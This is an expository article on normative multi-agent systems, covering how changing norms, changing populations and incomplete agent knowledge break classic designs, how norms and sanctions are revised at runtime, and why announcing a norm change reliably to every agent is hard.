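# Norms that change and agents that miss them: how open multi-agent systems break and how agents recover the rules at runtime

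## What a normative system is and the four assumptions many of them make

A normative multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents that coordinate using norms. An agent is a program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that pursues goals by perceiving its surroundings and choosing its own actions. A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do under given conditions, usually with a consequence for breaking it. A system's normative system consists of its norms and the means of announcing, monitoring and enforcing them. Researchers took the idea from human societies, where traffic rules, contracts and customs let strangers work together without negotiating every move. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) collects applications that include autonomous vehicles, wireless grids, data licensing and virtual worlds.

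Suppose 20 robots fetch and store goods in a warehouse. The aisles are just wide enough for two robots to pass, so every robot keeps to the right. At step 100 of the shift, the operator changes the rule to keep left. Another rule, in force all day, bars the robots from the loading bay, where people are unloading trucks.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes a keep-right rule for mobile robots on marked paths. If every robot obeys, no two meet head-on, and they need no traffic controller or negotiation to prevent it. The rule works because each robot can rely on how the others will behave. *Artificial Social Systems* (Moses and Tennenholtz), which grew out of manuscripts going back to 1990, uses the example of an intersection. If a waiting vehicle may pull out at any moment, no other vehicle can have a plan that is certain to get it across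 safely. A priority rule removes that possibility, so safe plans exist again.

### The parts of a norm

A norm has a duty type (obligation, prohibition or permission), an addressee, a condition under which it applies, sometimes a deadline, and usually a sanction, meaning a penalty or other adverse response to a violation. The two warehouse rules have no deadline, so the table adds a rule about dropped loads that has one.

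| Norm | Duty type | Addressee | Condition | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Obligation | Every robot | While moving in an aisle | None | 20 steps out of service |
| Stay out of the loading bay | Prohibition | Every robot | Always | None | 50 steps out of service |
| Report a dropped load | Obligation | The robot that dropped it | After a drop | 15 steps after the drop | Loss of the next charging slot |

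The reporting rule is general and creates no duty until its condition is met. When robot 4 drops a load at step 95, it acquires a concrete duty to report by step 110. Such a duty is called a norm instance, and its status changes over time. Singh (2024), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, describes these changes for a buyer's commitment to pay a seller if the seller delivers the goods. Delivery makes the commitment unconditional. The buyer then satisfies it by paying or violates it by never paying. If the goods never come and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires without being violated.

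A designer who wants the robots out of the loading bay can fit a gate that opens only for people. This is called regimentation, and it makes the violation impossible. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the robots able to enter and responds when one does. *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2007), the programme of a Dagstuhl research seminar, defines the field partly by the agents' freedom to decide whether to follow the norms. Andrighetto and colleagues likewise treat norms as part of social reality, which does not physically constrain anyone. On a strict reading, then, a gate replaces a norm rather than implementing one.

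The practical differences matter more to a builder. A gate stops even a robot that has no record of the ban, although the robot may wait in front of it for a long time. Gates work well for prohibitions but much less well for obligations, because no barrier can make a robot from another manufacturer send a report. Regimentation is also slow to change. If the operator had enforced the keep-right rule with rails in the floor, the switch at step 100 would mean removing them.

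Norms also differ in whether anyone has written them down. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) separates two research traditions. In one, norms are explicit, and agents hold them as beliefs or refer to them in an external record. In the other, a norm is a preferred action that agents pick up by interacting, and researchers say it has emerged once a set percentage of the population follows it. For example, robots that learned to move around the same building by trial and error might all keep right without any document or line of code requiring it. Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that implicit norms leave room for confusion, because different subgroups can adopt different norms and agents can disagree about which one prevails. An outsider cannot look up an implicit norm and has to infer it from what the others do.

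Agents built by different parties can enter and leave an open system while it runs, so outsiders are the normal case. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a vaccination campaign in which software acts for patients, clinics and vaccine stores in two countries. No single body controls all of these agents, and each country's health organisation follows its own policy. The rules on who is eligible can change often, for instance when a new variant of the virus appears, so a patient's agent that worked correctly last week may now be applying outdated rules.

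### Four assumptions in symbols

Let N(t) be the set of norms in force at step t, A(t) the set of agents present at that step, and K_i(t) the set of norms that agent i believes are in force. Here, an agent "believes" a norm is in force if the norm is in the record the agent consults when it chooses an action, whether that record is a line of code, a database entry or a sentence in a prompt. Many implementations of normative systems rely on some or all of the following four assumptions.

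1. Fixed norms: N(t) = N(0) at every step t.
2. Instant broadcast: when N changes at step t, the change is already in K_i(t) for every agent i in A(t).
3. Fixed population: A(t) = A(0) at every step t.
4. Complete knowledge: K_i(t) = N(t) for every agent i in A(t), at every step t.

These assumptions are related. Instant broadcast matters only when the norms change. Complete knowledge at every step implies instant broadcast, since an agent whose record always matches N must have received each change the moment it happened. The reverse does not hold, because a broadcast carries only changes. A robot that left the factory without the loading-bay rule can receive every later announcement on time and still lack that rule.

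If a designer loads every norm into every agent at step 0, the agents have complete knowledge from then on, provided that they forget nothing, the population is fixed, and either the norms never change or every change reaches every agent immediately. Without a fixed population, the guarantee fails even in a warehouse whose rules never change. A robot that joins at step 150 missed the initial loading, and nobody will repeat the old instructions unless someone has arranged for it. A builder therefore cannot simply repair the assumptions one at a time, because a perfect system for broadcasting changes does not help latecomers, and a perfect briefing for latecomers does not help a robot that was out of radio range when a rule changed.

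### Missing norms, stale norms and disobedience

A missing norm is in N(t) but not in K_i(t), meaning that it is in force but agent i does not know it. A stale norm is in K_i(t) but no longer in N(t), meaning that agent i still believes it is in force after someone changed or repealed it. An agent can also believe in a norm that was never in force, typically because it wrongly inferred the norm from the behaviour of others. Agent i has complete knowledge when K_i(t) = N(t).

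In the warehouse, R stands for keep right, L for keep left and B for the loading-bay ban. N(t) is {R, B} before step 100 and {L, B} from step 100 on. Robot 7 is behind a steel rack when the change is announced, so its record K_7(100) is still {R, B}. Replacing one rule with another has caused two errors in that record: L is missing and R is stale. Two robots that meet in an aisle pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Robot 7 keeps right while the robot coming towards it keeps left, so they are on the same side of the aisle and collide. If all 20 robots had missed the announcement, they would all have kept right and passed safely.

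An agent that misses an addition lacks a current norm, while one that misses a repeal holds a stale norm. Robot 21 joins at step 150 and learns only that traffic keeps left, so K_21(150) = {L}. It has no stale norms, but it lacks B and may drive into the bay among the trucks. If the operator later repealed B by opening the bay to robots, a robot that missed the change would hold B as a stale norm. It would keep taking the longer route without breaking any rule, so a monitor that checked only for violations would not detect the error.

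Not knowing a norm is different from knowing it and breaking it. Suppose robot 12 has B in its record, decides that the time saved by the shortcut through the bay outweighs the sanction, and goes through. On camera, its behaviour looks the same as robot 21's. A heavier sanction may change what robot 12 does next time, but robot 21 needs to learn the rule, and a penalty helps it only if the penalty also reveals what the offence was. Robot 7 is a harder case still, because it breaks the current norm by following the previous one. Compliance doesn't prove knowledge either, since robot 21 would have no violations if it never got a job near the bay.

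Obedience is therefore a separate assumption from the four above, and much early work made it as well. The theory of artificial social systems assumes that agents obey the designer's laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged this and added that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. An open system can thus lose both obedience and complete knowledge at once because different people built its agents. A count of violations then combines those by agents that chose to disobey with those by agents that didn't know the norm.

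### Where the assumptions enter real designs

The clearest case is the off-line social law, a set of restrictions that designers work out before the system starts and programmers build into every agent. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a project to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not write all of them, but if everyone programmed as they liked, the robots would conflict constantly and need either a central arbiter, which would be overloaded, or negotiation at every step. A social law instead lets each programmer work independently within shared restrictions. Formally, it is a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the condition under which the law forbids it. The law is "useful" if it leaves every agent a lawful plan for getting from any state in a chosen set to any other state in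 that set, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves it efficiently in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not think this ruled out the approach, because designers need to compute the law only once, provided the characteristics of the system do not change. Fixed norms therefore helped justify a long computation, since the system could use the resulting law for a long time.

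Their traffic laws govern robots moving on an n by n grid, whose rows and columns can stand for the paths of a warehouse. Robots that cannot sense one another have to snake through every position in a fixed order, so a trip may take on the order of n² steps. If robots can sense their immediate neighbours, the law can instead define a coarser grid of one-way lanes and give priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. A trip that would take t steps in an empty building then takes about t + 2n. This guarantee holds only if every robot follows the law.

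Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted an open system, in which people could add and remove robots without reprogramming the rest, and their law largely achieves this. But each square of the coarser grid measures 2m by 2m positions, where m is the number of robots. Removing robots does no harm. Adding more than the planned number takes the system outside the theorem, and restoring the guarantee means computing larger squares, which changes the law for every robot in the building. The norms N therefore depend on an assumption about the population A(t), so a builder who lets the population change may have to let the norms change too.

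Moses and Tennenholtz went further and made agents' awareness of the law a formal condition. In their model, a normative system specifies which actions each agent may legally take in each possible situation. One requirement, which they call epistemological adequacy, is that the same actions must be legal for an agent in any two situations it cannot tell apart. An agent therefore always knows what it may do, and the model cannot describe a missing norm.

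This condition may idealise agents, but it also works as a test for norms. The rule "keep right until step 100, then keep left" fails the test for a robot with neither a clock nor a radio, because steps 99 and 100 look identical to the robot but different actions are legal in them. A designer who took the condition seriously would reject the rule or give the robot a clock. The condition cannot cover a rule that the operator thinks of at step 99, when the system is already running.

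The designers had good reasons to settle matters in advance. Moses and Tennenholtz list three: designers have more computing power and time than agents in the middle of a task, a good law prevents many conflicts from arising, and the environment is still easy to alter before the start, for example by adding traffic lights. There was also a mathematical reason, because one of their complexity proofs depends on the lawful plans being common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. If some agents may be unaware of the law, a planner must again allow for a vehicle pulling out at any moment, and the law no longer provides the guarantee that justified it.

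These researchers recognized that their assumptions might not always hold, and research on systems without fixed norms is about as old as research on systems with them. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking how vulnerable a society is to agents that disobey, and what to do when laws cannot be designed off-line because the makeup of the agents is unknown in advance or changes over time. They were already running experiments on whether agents could converge on a law by trial and error, and had published the first results in 1992. Moses and Tennenholtz noted that a social system may be stable or may change over time.

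The assumptions persisted anyway because they are convenient to program. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) notes that developers of traditional normative agents typically write domain knowledge into them as logical formulas. In many cases the agent has the norm from the outset, which the paper calls unrealistic for open systems where norms change. Morris-Martin and colleagues observe that a norm set designed off-line typically stays fixed for the lifetime of the system, even as a changing environment makes parts of it irrelevant. They found a subtler version of the problem in work on norm synthesis, the automatic creation of norms. Some of that work revises norms while the system runs, but it assumes that the agents will adopt the new set or that the system will regiment it, and does not address how the new norms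 get from N to K_i.

The same assumptions have returned with agents built on large language models. A developer can train norms into the model by fine-tuning, which Savarimuthu and colleagues note yields a static set, or write them into the prompt. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, report that frameworks for teams of such agents, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, often give each agent a static, human-written profile to keep it consistent with its role. They also point out that a fact supplied in a prompt does not change the underlying model and applies only to the current query or session.

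If a language model controls each of the 20 robots and has both warehouse rules in its prompt, the assumption of complete knowledge holds at step 0. At step 100 the operator edits the master copy of the rules. Unless the robots fetch the current rules each time they act, their running sessions still contain the old text, so all 20 keep right. They breach the new norm but don't collide. Collisions become a risk when one robot restarts, loads the new prompt and enters an aisle on the left side.

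## Changing norms while the system is running

The warehouse operator's switch from keep right to keep left at step 100 breaks the assumption that norms are fixed. Even if every robot learns of the change at once, the operator still has to decide who may make such a change, how it takes effect while robots are halfway down the aisles, and what happens to duties the old norms have already created.

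### Why norms written in advance stop fitting

Designers often cannot foresee every state that a system and its surroundings will reach, as Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz argue in *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018). The goals also change as the people in charge add, drop and reprioritize them. One of the paper's examples is a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. Someone who set the limit with only safety in mind would have had no reason to notice this conflict.

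A norm can also have the right content but the wrong sanction. In another of the paper's examples, a €5 fine is too small to keep drivers below 50 km/h, and the neighbourhood is too noisy. However, *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) points out that a strong penalty can deprive the system of the punished member's contribution. In the warehouse, a robot that enters the loading bay is put out of service for 50 steps. If four of the 20 robots are penalised at once, the operator loses a fifth of the fleet for that time.

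The right fine also depends on which agents are present. In *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) describe each agent partly by the largest fine it would pay to do what it wants. In one example, 60% of the agents would pay up to 2 units, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. Any fine deters the last group, a fine above 2 also deters the first, and a fine above 3 deters everyone. In an open system, the agents that arrive later may be willing to pay more, so a fine that used to deter violations can stop working even though the norms haven't changed.

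### From proposal to new norm

A human designer usually proposes the change after reading records of past runs. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, call this tedious and prone to error. A monitoring program or the agents themselves can propose the change instead. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe earlier work by Riveret and colleagues in which each agent submits a norm based on its own experience and all the agents vote on the most common submission.

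When an agent has a stake in a norm change it proposes, it is better for another party to decide whether to adopt it. Robot 12 takes the shortcut through the loading bay, so it would gain if the ban were repealed. The people unloading trucks would not gain, and they have no vote among the robots.

A change can add a norm, repeal one, or edit any part of one, such as the addressee or the sanction. Dell'Anna and colleagues classify changes by their effect on which behaviour violates the norms. Let Viol(N) be the set of possible courses of events that violate at least one norm in N. Replacing N with N′ is a relaxation if Viol(N′) is a proper subset of Viol(N), and a strengthening if it is a proper superset. Any other change is an alteration.

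The council could relax the norm on the slow road in several ways. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts the lawful trip to 30 minutes. Applying the old limit only to the first half of the road means 20 minutes for the first 5 km, which leaves 15 minutes for the rest, enough at 20 km/h. The council could also keep the limit and cut the fine to €5. The same trips would still be violations, but more drivers would speed and arrive on time. The objective would then depend on people breaking the norm, which is an odd way to design a system.

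This classification also helps a builder roughly estimate how much harm a missed announcement can do. An agent that misses a relaxation and still follows the old norms also complies with the new ones, though it may waste time, while an agent that misses a strengthening may commit violations. The switch from right to left is an alteration, and a robot that keeps obeying the old rule breaks the new one in every aisle. When a revision relaxes some norms and tightens others, the designer has to compare the whole old set with the whole new one, because the labels for individual norms no longer show how much harm a missed announcement can do.

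The operator must also choose when the new norm takes effect. Suppose two robots are passing each other at step 100, each on its right. If both switch sides immediately to obey the new rule, they will collide. A temporary norm prevents this by barring robots from entering an aisle from step 90 onward and requiring any robot already inside to leave by step 100. The length of the pause depends on the longest aisle and the slowest robot, and the robots do less work while it lasts.

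### What happens to duties already created

*Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010) distinguishes general norms, called norm schemes, from the norm instances that arise from them, and provides separate rules for changing each. An operator can then extend one robot's deadline without changing the general norm, or repeal the general norm while keeping the duties it has already produced.

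Robot 4 drops a load at step 95 and must file a report by step 110. At step 100, the operator repeals the reporting rule. The operator can keep robot 4's duty to report, cancel it or convert it into a different duty.

| Treatment | What robot 4 owes after step 100 | What the system must do | If robot 4 misses the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | A report by step 110 | Hold the old deadline and sanction on file | It reports, as it should |
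| Cancel | Nothing | Find and close every open duty | It sends a report nobody needs |
| Convert | A new duty, perhaps with a new deadline | Translate each old duty into a new one | It may violate the new duty |

Keeping the duty makes sense if somebody relies on the report. Perhaps the operator repealed the rule because cameras will detect dropped loads from step 100 on. The cameras may have missed a load that fell at step 95, so the report still matters. The drawback is that the monitor has to keep enforcing a repealed norm. This could last until step 114, when a duty created by a drop at step 99 would end.

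If the operator repealed the rule because the reporting channel had failed, cancelling the duty is sensible, since keeping it would punish robot 4 for something it cannot do. But cancelling also rewards delay, so robots that can predict a repeal would learn to wait. Robot 4 waited and now owes nothing, while another robot that dropped a load at step 95 did the work of reporting it at step 97.

Conversion needs the most care. Suppose the operator replaces the rule with a stricter one that requires a report within 5 steps of the drop. Counting from the drop puts robot 4's deadline at step 100, when the rule changes, so the robot has no time to comply. Counting from the change instead gives it until step 105. The programmer has to specify which starting point to use for every kind of duty the revision affects.

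Formal definitions of a norm do not always cover these cases. In the 2018 analysis by Dell'Anna and colleagues, a duty lasts until the agent fulfils it, violates it or reaches the deadline. Read literally, this means robot 4's duty still applies after the revision, because the definition does not include revision among the things that end a duty.

Repealing a norm leaves open what happens to sanctions already imposed under it. Suppose robot 9 failed to report a drop and lost its charging slot at step 90. An ordinary repeal applies only to later events, so the penalty stands. The operator could instead treat the norm as if it had never applied, which lawyers call annulment, and robot 9 would then have a claim to compensation. Annulment suits a norm that was a mistake from the start, such as one that punished robots for loads that people had knocked off. A fine is easy to refund, but a lost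 charging slot is hard to make up for, because by step 100 robot 9 may have run flat and delayed other deliveries, and giving it an extra slot now takes one from another robot. The operator can undo either kind of sanction only if the log links it to the norm behind it.

### Revision driven by measured outcomes

A program can revise norms by monitoring whether the system meets its objectives. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, simulated a city in which 10% of the cars drive themselves. The city council can oblige those cars to follow routes from an adaptive or a static navigation service, and can oblige junctions to use adaptive lights, static lights or priority panels. This gives 12 possible norm sets, including the empty one. The best set may depend on whether it is day or night and whether the weather is normal or extreme. Choosing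 a set for each of these four contexts gives 20,736 possible combinations, far too many to try in turn on live traffic.

The program records when cars and junctions obey or violate each norm and whether travel times and accidents stay within target. It feeds the records into a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the probability of one event depends on others. Once new data no longer shift the estimates much, the program checks whether the objectives are likely enough to be met. If they are not, it picks the context with the worst results and examines each norm there:

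- If the objectives do better with the norm switched off, it disables or relaxes the norm.
- If they do better when agents violate the norm, it relaxes it.
- If they do better under obedience and failures tend to come with violations, it strengthens or replaces the norm.
- If failures come even with obedience, it leaves the norm alone or strengthens it.

In the simulation, this approach reached acceptable norm sets with fewer revisions than a search that ignored the evidence about norms. The program assumes that the population behaves consistently, because otherwise the estimates might never settle. The study also assumed regimentation, so it did not need to account for agents that had not heard of a change.

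Their 2019 study dropped regimentation and revised the sanctions instead. The probability of meeting the objectives, written P(O), splits into two parts:

P(O) = P(O | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(O | violated) × P(violated)

If the violation rate changes by Δ and the two conditional probabilities stay the same, P(O) changes by Δ × [P(O | violated) − P(O | obeyed)]. Suppose a system meets its objectives 80% of the time when agents obey and 40% when they violate, and agents violate half the time. P(O) is then 60%. To reach 70%, the violation rate has to change by 0.1 / (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.25, from 50% to 25%. The program then looks for the fine that should bring the rate closest to 25%, given what the agents are willing to pay. Dell'Anna and colleagues call this strategy "sensitivity". A simpler strategy, "synergy", works out only whether violations should rise or fall and moves to the nearest untried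 fine that should push them that way.

They tested both on a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. The speed limit was 3 or 8 metres per second. Each of four contexts could have one of four fines, which gave 256 combinations. They also varied the mix of cautious and brave drivers.

Sensitivity needed 4.98 steps on average to find a good combination, and synergy needed 14.73. Three strategies that ignored the evidence averaged 92.39, but one of them was very slow, so the average exaggerates the new methods' advantage. The best of the three needed only 31.48. In one scenario synergy took 50 steps, against about 29 for that strategy. Most drivers in that scenario were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second. Only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and all of them required some drivers to break the limit. In one context the violation rate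 had to lie between 9% and 17%, a range so narrow that knowing which way to adjust was little help.

The result depends on well-informed drivers. At every simulation step, each driver chose a speed based on the current norm, including its fine. The program also had the drivers' preferences and monitors that never missed a violation. If a driver still believes an old fine applies, raising the fine does not change that driver's choice, and the program may treat higher fines as ineffective.

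### Revision requested by the agents

Averages can look good even when a few agents cannot do their jobs, so Morris-Martin and colleagues start from a single agent's complaint. Their 2023 system implements part of the norm-emergence framework they outlined in 2020. Each ordinary agent belongs to a synthesiser agent, which handles requests for new or revised norms and sees only what its own agents do.

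An agent that runs into trouble reports the action it tried, what happened, what it expected to happen and why it expected that. The synthesiser first discards reports of problems that no change of norms could or should resolve. For the rest, it records the state in which the action took place, along with up to three states before and three after, and passes this record to XHAIL, a learning program that revises logical rules until they fit a set of examples of what should and should not happen. The rules are written in InstAL, a language for describing how events create and remove permissions, duties and other facts.

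If XHAIL finds a revision, the other synthesisers vote on it. Each checks whether its own agents could still carry out the action successfully under the revised norms. A revision that wins a majority goes to an agent called the Oracle, which rejects anything on a stored list of unacceptable revisions. If the Oracle approves the revision, the system replaces the old norms and informs the agents.

The researchers tried this on eight ordinary agents and two synthesisers exploring two rooms in a simulated building. In one experiment, a rule penalised the first agent to enter an empty room. Some agent had to enter first, so the agents could not use the building without breaking the rule. The penalised agent left the room and complained, and the right response was to delete the rule. The researchers planted different faults in the other experiments.

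| Fault in the norms | Correct revision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the first agent in a room | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| No rule recording that an agent has entered a room | Add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| Capacity limit with no exception for meetings | Add the exception | 8 of 8 |
| First-agent penalty, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the penalty and the condition | 8 of 8 |

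All five failures came from incomplete records. To see what an action led to, a synthesiser also needs the state after it, and that state is missing from its record if an agent belonging to the other synthesiser acted next. XHAIL found no solution in two of the runs, and in the other three it never finished and the researchers stopped it by hand. They note that in a live system the same problem will probably come up again and give the learner another chance.

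The capacity experiment shows how much the system depends on the Oracle. Some proposals would have deleted the capacity limit, and the Oracle rejected them because someone had put that deletion on its list. A harmful revision that nobody had thought of would have passed. The agents always obeyed the norms and blamed the norms for every violation they noticed, so the experiments do not show how the system would handle an agent that, like robot 12, complains about a useful rule because it wants the shortcut. A person also had to mark which rules XHAIL could revise, because the search would otherwise have been too large.

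The simulated environment applied the current norms to every action and returned the result to the agent that had acted, so an agent encountered the new norms the next time it tried to enter a room, even if it had not heard of the change. The experiments did not test lost or late messages. *Decentralised Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, 2020) sets out a wider model with a separate stage in which all agents learn of the change and a later one in which they decide whether to adopt it. In a November 2025 talk, *Evolving Normative Systems*, De Vos still described the implementation as covering only the creation of norms and listed "norm internalisation" as future work.

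The two approaches miss different problems. A system that waits for requests would never act on the noisy road, because no single car has a reason to request a change. A program that tracks average travel time would overlook the one robot that cannot get through a door. A builder could run both, but would then need to decide which one prevails when the agents ask for a norm that the program has just removed based on its measurements.

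### Checking guarantees before the change

A list of forbidden revisions is a weak safeguard because small edits can have distant effects. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general check. It models a system as a set of states, with a table giving the next state for every combination of the agents' actions. A change of norms is an edit to this model, which can alter a fact in a state, redirect a transition or add a state. The paper's logic, LAMB, can express statements of the form "after this edit, these agents can guarantee that outcome", and a program can test them before anyone applies the edit.

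In one example, two agents each choose action *a* or action *b*, and the system moves to another state only if they choose the same action. Neither agent alone can keep the system where it is, because the other may match its choice. Redirecting a single transition, so that the system also stays put when both choose *a*, lets the first agent keep it there for good by always choosing *a*. If the second agent also chooses *a*, the redirected transition keeps the system in place, and if it chooses *b*, the system stays because the choices don't match. In a warehouse, a new priority rule at one junction might let one robot block an aisle in the same way.

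In the same model, a guarantee that holds under regimentation can fail when the designer switches to sanctions. Under regimentation, the forbidden action leads back to the state it started from, so the bad state stays out of reach. A sanction leaves the action possible and adds a copy of the resulting state in which the agent also owes a fine. For example, a guarantee that no robot ever enters the loading bay can hold with a gate in place and fail after the gate is replaced with a fine.

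Testing a given change takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can be enormous because it lists every combination of actions. With 20 robots and four actions each, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations per state. Deciding whether a repair up to a given size exists is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law. A system that keeps revising its norms has to solve this problem again for each repair.

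Even a successful check proves only that the agents can bring about the outcome under the new rules, not that they know about those rules and will act on them.

### How often to change the norms

There is little direct evidence on the effects of how often norms change. *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman, COINE workshop, 2025) simulates five players sharing a resource. The resource regrows fastest at a stock of 25,000 units, where it gains 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player. Each player may take up to 1,500 units per turn, so if everyone takes the maximum, they use up the resource twice as fast as it can ever regrow.

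A regulator tries to prevent this by setting a consumption limit and a fine for exceeding it. The regulator and the players all learn by trial and error. The researchers let the regulator revise the norm every 50, 100, 200 or 500 player steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and ran each case 10 times. With 500 steps between revisions, the regulator could set the norm only twice in an episode.

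More frequent revision generally worked better. With a revision every 50 steps, the players' total consumption climbed to around 600,000 units per episode, the highest of the four cases, but fell by a third at about the 4,000th episode. Cheang and colleagues suspect that an instability in the learning method caused the drop, but they did not test this. With a revision every 200 steps, consumption did not settle at the level of the faster cases, and with one every 500 steps, it never reached that level.

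A second experiment kept the revision period at 100 steps and fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Consumption settled at a higher level with the two largest multipliers. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier did not noticeably help, so in this experiment it was enough to set a heavy fine once and revise only the limit. The researchers caution that multipliers above 3 might have different effects.

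These results do not show that frequent change is harmless. A regulator that acts ten times as often in an episode of the same length also gets ten times as much practice, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more up-to-date norms from the benefit of a better-trained regulator. The setup also made change easy. Each player observed the current limit and fine before every turn, so nobody acted on an outdated norm, and the regulator received no penalty for revising the norms.

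Changing norms disrupts real systems. A program that learns from outcomes needs time after each revision to gather data, and revising again too soon makes it unclear which norm produced the results. The ring-road study's synergy strategy limits the disruption by choosing the untried fine closest to the current one. Cheang and colleagues also capped how far the regulator could move the limit and the fine in one revision.

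The delay before agents learn of a change also limits how often norms can safely change. If news takes 10 steps to reach the warehouse robots and the operator changes the traffic rule every 500 steps, some robots may be following the old rule 2% of the time. If the operator changes it every 50 steps, that share rises to 20%, and the robots risk head-on collisions during each of those steps.

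## Getting a norm change to every agent

When the operator announces the switch to keep left, some robots may hear of it late and others not at all. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 20 robots independently has a 10% chance of missing any given transmission. The chance that all 20 receive a single announcement is then 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the operator sends it three times, a robot misses every copy with probability 0.001, and the chance of reaching the whole fleet rises to about 98%.

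That 98% holds only if each copy is lost independently of the others. If the operator sends all three copies while robot 7 is behind the steel rack, it will probably miss all three. Spacing the copies out over time works better than sending them in a burst.

The harm from a lost announcement depends on the norm. Each robot that learns of the loading-bay ban makes the bay safer, even if others never hear of it. The keep-left rule protects two robots only if both follow it. When 10 of the 20 robots have switched, 100 of the 190 possible pairs (53%) follow conflicting rules. When only two have switched, or all but two, 36 pairs (19%) do. No pairs conflicted before the announcement, so a half-delivered change can be worse than none. The danger lasts throughout the mixed-version period, from the first robot's switch to the last one's.

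### Why messages cannot guarantee a joint switch

If messages can get lost, the robots cannot avoid a mixed-version period by confirming to one another that they are ready. Halpern and Moses (1990) proved this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using a puzzle that Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals on separate hilltops will win only if they attack together, and their only messenger may be captured. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without knowing that B received the proposal. B sends an acknowledgement but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

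Now replace the generals with two robots that share an aisle and want to change sides at the same moment. The proof needs four premises:

1. Each robot acts only on its own history, meaning what it started with, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock.
2. Messages may stop arriving at any time, and a robot that hears nothing cannot rule out that its own messages got lost.
3. If no message ever arrives, neither robot switches.
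4. Whenever one robot switches, the other switches at the same moment.

Suppose the robots switch after k + 1 messages have arrived. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, so by premise 1 the sender would have switched even if the message had been lost. By premise 4, the other robot would then have switched too, so k messages were enough. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that the robots would switch with no messages at all. That contradicts premise 3, so robots that satisfy all four premises never switch.

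The general result concerns common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses showed that generals who attack under a correct protocol must have common knowledge of the attack. They also showed that unreliable messages never create common knowledge. If a group has it after any number of deliveries, it would have had it at that time even if nothing had arrived. In the generals' exchange, each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and no finite number of levels is enough.

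A builder can avoid the result by dropping one of the premises. Premise 3 fails if the robots share a clock and were programmed from the start to switch at a set time, because each robot can then use the clock to know when to switch. This doesn't help with a change that the operator thinks of during the shift. The other options are a better network or a goal weaker than a simultaneous switch.

| What the network provides | What the robots can guarantee |
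|---|---|
| Messages may get lost | No coordinated switch, though a high probability of one is possible |
| Every message arrives, with no time limit | Every robot switches eventually |
| Every copy of a broadcast arrives within the same short interval | All robots switch within that interval |
| Delivery has a time limit and clocks nearly agree | All robots switch at the same reading on their own clocks |
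| Delivery has a time limit and all robots share one exact clock | All robots switch simultaneously |

The proof for the first row rules out even the weaker guarantee that when one robot switches, the other eventually will.

Even when every message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about the delay can prevent common knowledge. Suppose every message between the two robots takes either no time or exactly 10 steps, and neither robot can tell which. Each further level of knowledge about the other robot's knowledge then takes another 10 steps, so the robots never reach common knowledge. If every message took exactly 10 steps, they would reach it 10 steps after the message was sent. Halpern and Moses argued that practically every real system has some uncertainty about message delay.

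Real systems still coordinate all the time, and few tasks need absolute simultaneity. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) redefines common knowledge so that it can arise in changing settings where the traditional kind does not. The new definition may simplify the analysis, but every agent still needs to receive the message announcing a norm change.

### Acknowledging and resending

The operator can send the change to each robot, wait for an acknowledgement, and resend it to any robot that does not reply. Each announcement needs an identifier so that a robot that receives it twice applies it only once. The operator also needs an accurate list of the robots in the building.

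Suppose acknowledgements also get lost 10% of the time and the operator tries each robot up to three times. This takes about 25 announcements and 22 acknowledgements on average, compared with 60 announcements if the operator sends each one three times. Both methods reach all 20 robots 98% of the time. Acknowledgements also let the operator confirm that every robot has received the change, but only 87% of the time, because sometimes a robot receives it and all its replies are lost.

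If robot 7 has not answered when the switch is due, cancelling the switch is risky, because the cancellation can also get lost, and then only some robots would switch. It is safer to keep the aisles closed until somebody finds robot 7 or cuts its power.

### Gossip and public notices

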